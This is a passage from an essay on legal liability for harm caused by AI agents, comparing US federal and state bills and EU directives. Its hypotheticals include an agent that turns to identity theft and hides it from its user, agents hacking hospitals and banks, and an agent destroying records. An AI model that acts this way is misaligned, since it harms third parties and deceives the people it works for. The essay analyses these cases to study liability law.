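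At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 about AI agents that break into computers, Senator Hawley said that companies that recklessly make such agents should be responsible if one crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. Paul Ohm, a law professor, warned that hacking laws written for people may require proof of intent, and urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

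Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy chose a different rule for their AI Agent Accountability Act, which they had introduced by 1 October (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill's terms. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. A business or person operating an agent would be liable if they knew the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

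For developers, this is a duty of care. Frontier developers all know that their agents can hack, so the argument in court would be about whether their safeguards were reasonable. If they were, the developer owes nothing, however much damage its agent does. Hugging Face could probably have used such a law against OpenAI after the July break-in, because it wouldn't have had to show physical damage and OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

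The bill would also make developers criminally liable, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. The impossibility objection doesn't apply directly, because a developer can take reasonable precautions. But Gardner's complaint about criminal codes written in terms of reasonableness does apply, most strongly to AI agents, for which there are few settled standards. A legislature could address much of that complaint by keeping the civil claim as drafted and limiting the crime to recklessness, the word Hawley used at the hearing.

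A week later Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### Rhode Island and Illinois

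Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, is a narrower kind of strict liability. Weil gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that stealing people's identities is the easiest way, and hides this from the user. The victims can't sue the user for carelessness, and they may not be able to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. To hold the developer liable under the bill, they need only prove that the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the agent intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

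Some torts depend on a person's state of mind. If a jury would infer from someone's behaviour that they meant to deceive, the bill lets the jury presume the same about an AI system that behaved that way, unless the developer gives jurors reason not to.

The hospital would have a good claim, since a person who knowingly destroyed its records would have committed a tort and the billing firm had no reason to expect it. A doctor who makes a reasonable but wrong diagnosis commits no tort, so the developer of a medical chatbot wouldn't have to pay for a similar mistake. The bill therefore avoids some of the overcaution that broader strict liability could cause. It still leaves room for arguments about fault, because a developer can escape liability by showing that its customer should have seen the danger, which gives developers a reason to blame their customers in court.

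As Weil describes it, this bill is the closest of the group to a pure charge. It holds the developer liable when a model misbehaves and causes damage, however much the developer tested it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Senate Bill 3444, 2026), as Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February, would do nearly the opposite. A developer wouldn't be liable for certain large-scale harms if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report, followed the protocol before releasing the model, and didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill covers harm on almost the same scale as the Future of Life Institute's bill (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage), but only when the harm comes from weapons of mass destruction or from a model that, without meaningful human involvement, does what would be a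 crime if a person did it. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

This is a conduct rule in the form of a safe harbour, which protects developers that take certain steps. The steps are optional, but a developer that skips them could face ruinous lawsuits. The bill gives developers far more assurance than any of the others, but it makes the victims of a catastrophe bear their losses even if the developer was careless.

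The steps are weak. The protocol has to describe how the developer tests its models and what it may do about the dangers it finds, but the developer chooses the tests and the danger levels. The protection depends on following the protocol before release, so a developer that later neglected to monitor its model would still be protected unless the neglect was reckless. Shavell's objection to treating compliance as a complete defence applies fully here, because a developer that has complied has little financial reason to do more.

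### The European directives

The European Union has taken a third course by extending its existing law on defective products to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, once member states have written it into their own laws. Axios expects the directive to make it easier for people to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

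A claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, but has to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Unlike the AI LEAD Act, the directive doesn't require anyone to identify a better design. The court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and the case is so technical that proving it would be excessively difficult. It can also presume a defect if the company won't disclose relevant evidence.

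The hospital would get nothing under the directive, because only individuals can claim and destroyed data is covered only if nobody used it for professional purposes. But a patient who received the wrong treatment because the records were missing could claim for the injury.

The directive also allows a version of the impossibility objection as a legal defence. A company isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. A developer could say that no existing test would have revealed its agent's tendency to delete files. But this argument may fail if it is enough that everyone knew agents sometimes misbehave. In 1995 Germany's highest civil court refused the defence to a bottler whose mineral water bottle had exploded because of a tiny crack. The bottler said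 it couldn't have found the crack, but the court ruled against it because the danger of exploding bottles was well known. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its agents may go wrong in ways it can't detect would be liable.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue for carelessness. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty of care, the court would have presumed that the breach affected what the AI system did, as long as that was reasonably likely. The hospital whose developer skipped a test could have used that presumption. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses in Europe that lose money or data to a stranger's AI agent will therefore still depend on each country's ordinary law of fault.

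The main terms of these measures are as follows:

| Measure | Activity covered | Fault needed | Harm covered | Defences and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill | Developing, training or releasing frontier models | None | Catastrophic harm only | None listed; for published weights, foreseeable harm within five years |
| AI LEAD Act | Developing any AI system | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect | Harm to businesses and consumers | Someone else's modification was the only cause |
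| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developing or operating AI agents | For developers, lack of reasonable safeguards | Damage or loss from hacking | Reasonable safeguards |
| Rhode Island SB 358 | Developing AI systems | None by the developer | Harm from conduct that would be a tort if a person did it | The user or an intermediary intended or could have foreseen it |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developing frontier models | Intent or recklessness, if the developer has taken the listed steps | Weapons and autonomous crimes causing mass harm | Publishing a report and following a published protocol |
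| EU Product Liability Directive | Making or supplying products, including software | None, but the product must be defective | Injury and damage to individuals' property and data | Nobody could have discovered the defect |
| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Supplying or using AI systems | Fault under national law | Whatever national law covers | Disproving the presumed causal link |

### Which instrument should do most of the work

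Weil wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI law because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on strangers. For climate change, governments can use a tax instead, because they can measure a power station's emissions even though they can't trace a particular flood to it. Weil thinks a tax on AI risk would be hard to design, because nobody can say how much risk a developer's decision adds, but that people can often trace an accident to a particular system and its developer.

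Weil thinks regulators have a harder job than juries because they must estimate a model's danger before anything has gone wrong, while a jury at least knows how one system failed. This is fair for ordinary accidents, but it depends on there being an accident to learn from before a catastrophe.

Weil also thinks strict liability would spare developers from following different rules in each state. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier had argued for a federal moratorium on state AI laws, partly because companies would struggle to follow dozens of them. Weil replies that strict liability has no compliance requirements that could vary between states, since a developer has the same reason to make its models safe everywhere. This is true of a simple rule, but the actual bills are less uniform. One state might set the threshold at 100 deaths and another at ten, so a developer would still need lawyers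 to work out what it might owe in each.

By contrast, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in a 2024 article that liability should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. They doubted that lawsuits could deal with very large harms, and worried that court-made law would develop too slowly and that some developers would press ahead regardless of the damages they might owe. Weil replied that a legislature could settle the liability rules early and require developers to buy insurance.

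The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Weil accepts that developers may need direct government help to stop foreign governments from stealing their models, and that the open release of weights may need its own regulation. Subsidies might also be needed to pay for safety research, and international agreements to slow a race between developers. These exceptions cover much of the danger that worries supporters of regulation.

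In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan still puts regulation first, with negligence rather than strict liability alongside it. Shavell's comparison supports putting regulation first for catastrophes, because bankruptcy makes liability weakest where the harm is greatest. It gives less support to choosing negligence over strict liability. For accidents that a developer can pay for, strict liability can work with regulation at least as well as negligence can, as the example of the two developers shows.

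Weil's best argument against putting regulation first is that nobody can yet write rules that would make a very capable model safe. But regulators can write less ambitious rules that developers know how to follow, such as keeping logs, guarding a model's weights and reporting accidents. Some of these rules would make liability work better. In the example of the two developers, victims collected damages half the time. If better logs raised that to 60 percent, basic testing would cost the safer developer $4 million and save it $4.2 million in damages, so it would test without being ordered to. Strict liability and a rule about logs would then achieve the best result, minus the cost of keeping the logs.

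The Institute for Law & AI commentary calling for strict liability supports a combination of this kind. It defends the conduct rules in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and the penalties for breaking them. It would also make developers pay for harm even if they had followed every rule. This combination seems right, provided developers can actually follow the rules they are penalized for breaking.

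Abraham and Sharkey argue against a single liability rule for AI. They think it would usually be unworkable to treat every AI system as a product, to treat every one as a service, or to protect all of them from lawsuits as American law protects websites from liability for what their users post. Negligence might suit some uses, while products liability, strict liability or a special statute might suit others. The institute, also known as LawAI, has recommended one such division, in which developers and some deployers would be strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

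There is a good case for matching the rule to the harm, because the reasons for strict liability are strong when an agent destroys a stranger's data and weaker when a chatbot gives a patient mistaken advice. But Abraham and Sharkey point out that tort law has moved over centuries from many specialised rules towards a more uniform one, and they regard it as an open question whether courts can move in the other direction. The dividing lines between rules would also produce odd results, as with the 25 and 26 hospitals.

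A developer of a general-purpose agent couldn't know before release which of these rules would apply to harm the agent caused. The developer would have to plan for several at once, as a blasting company already does because its explosions and its lorries fall under different rules.
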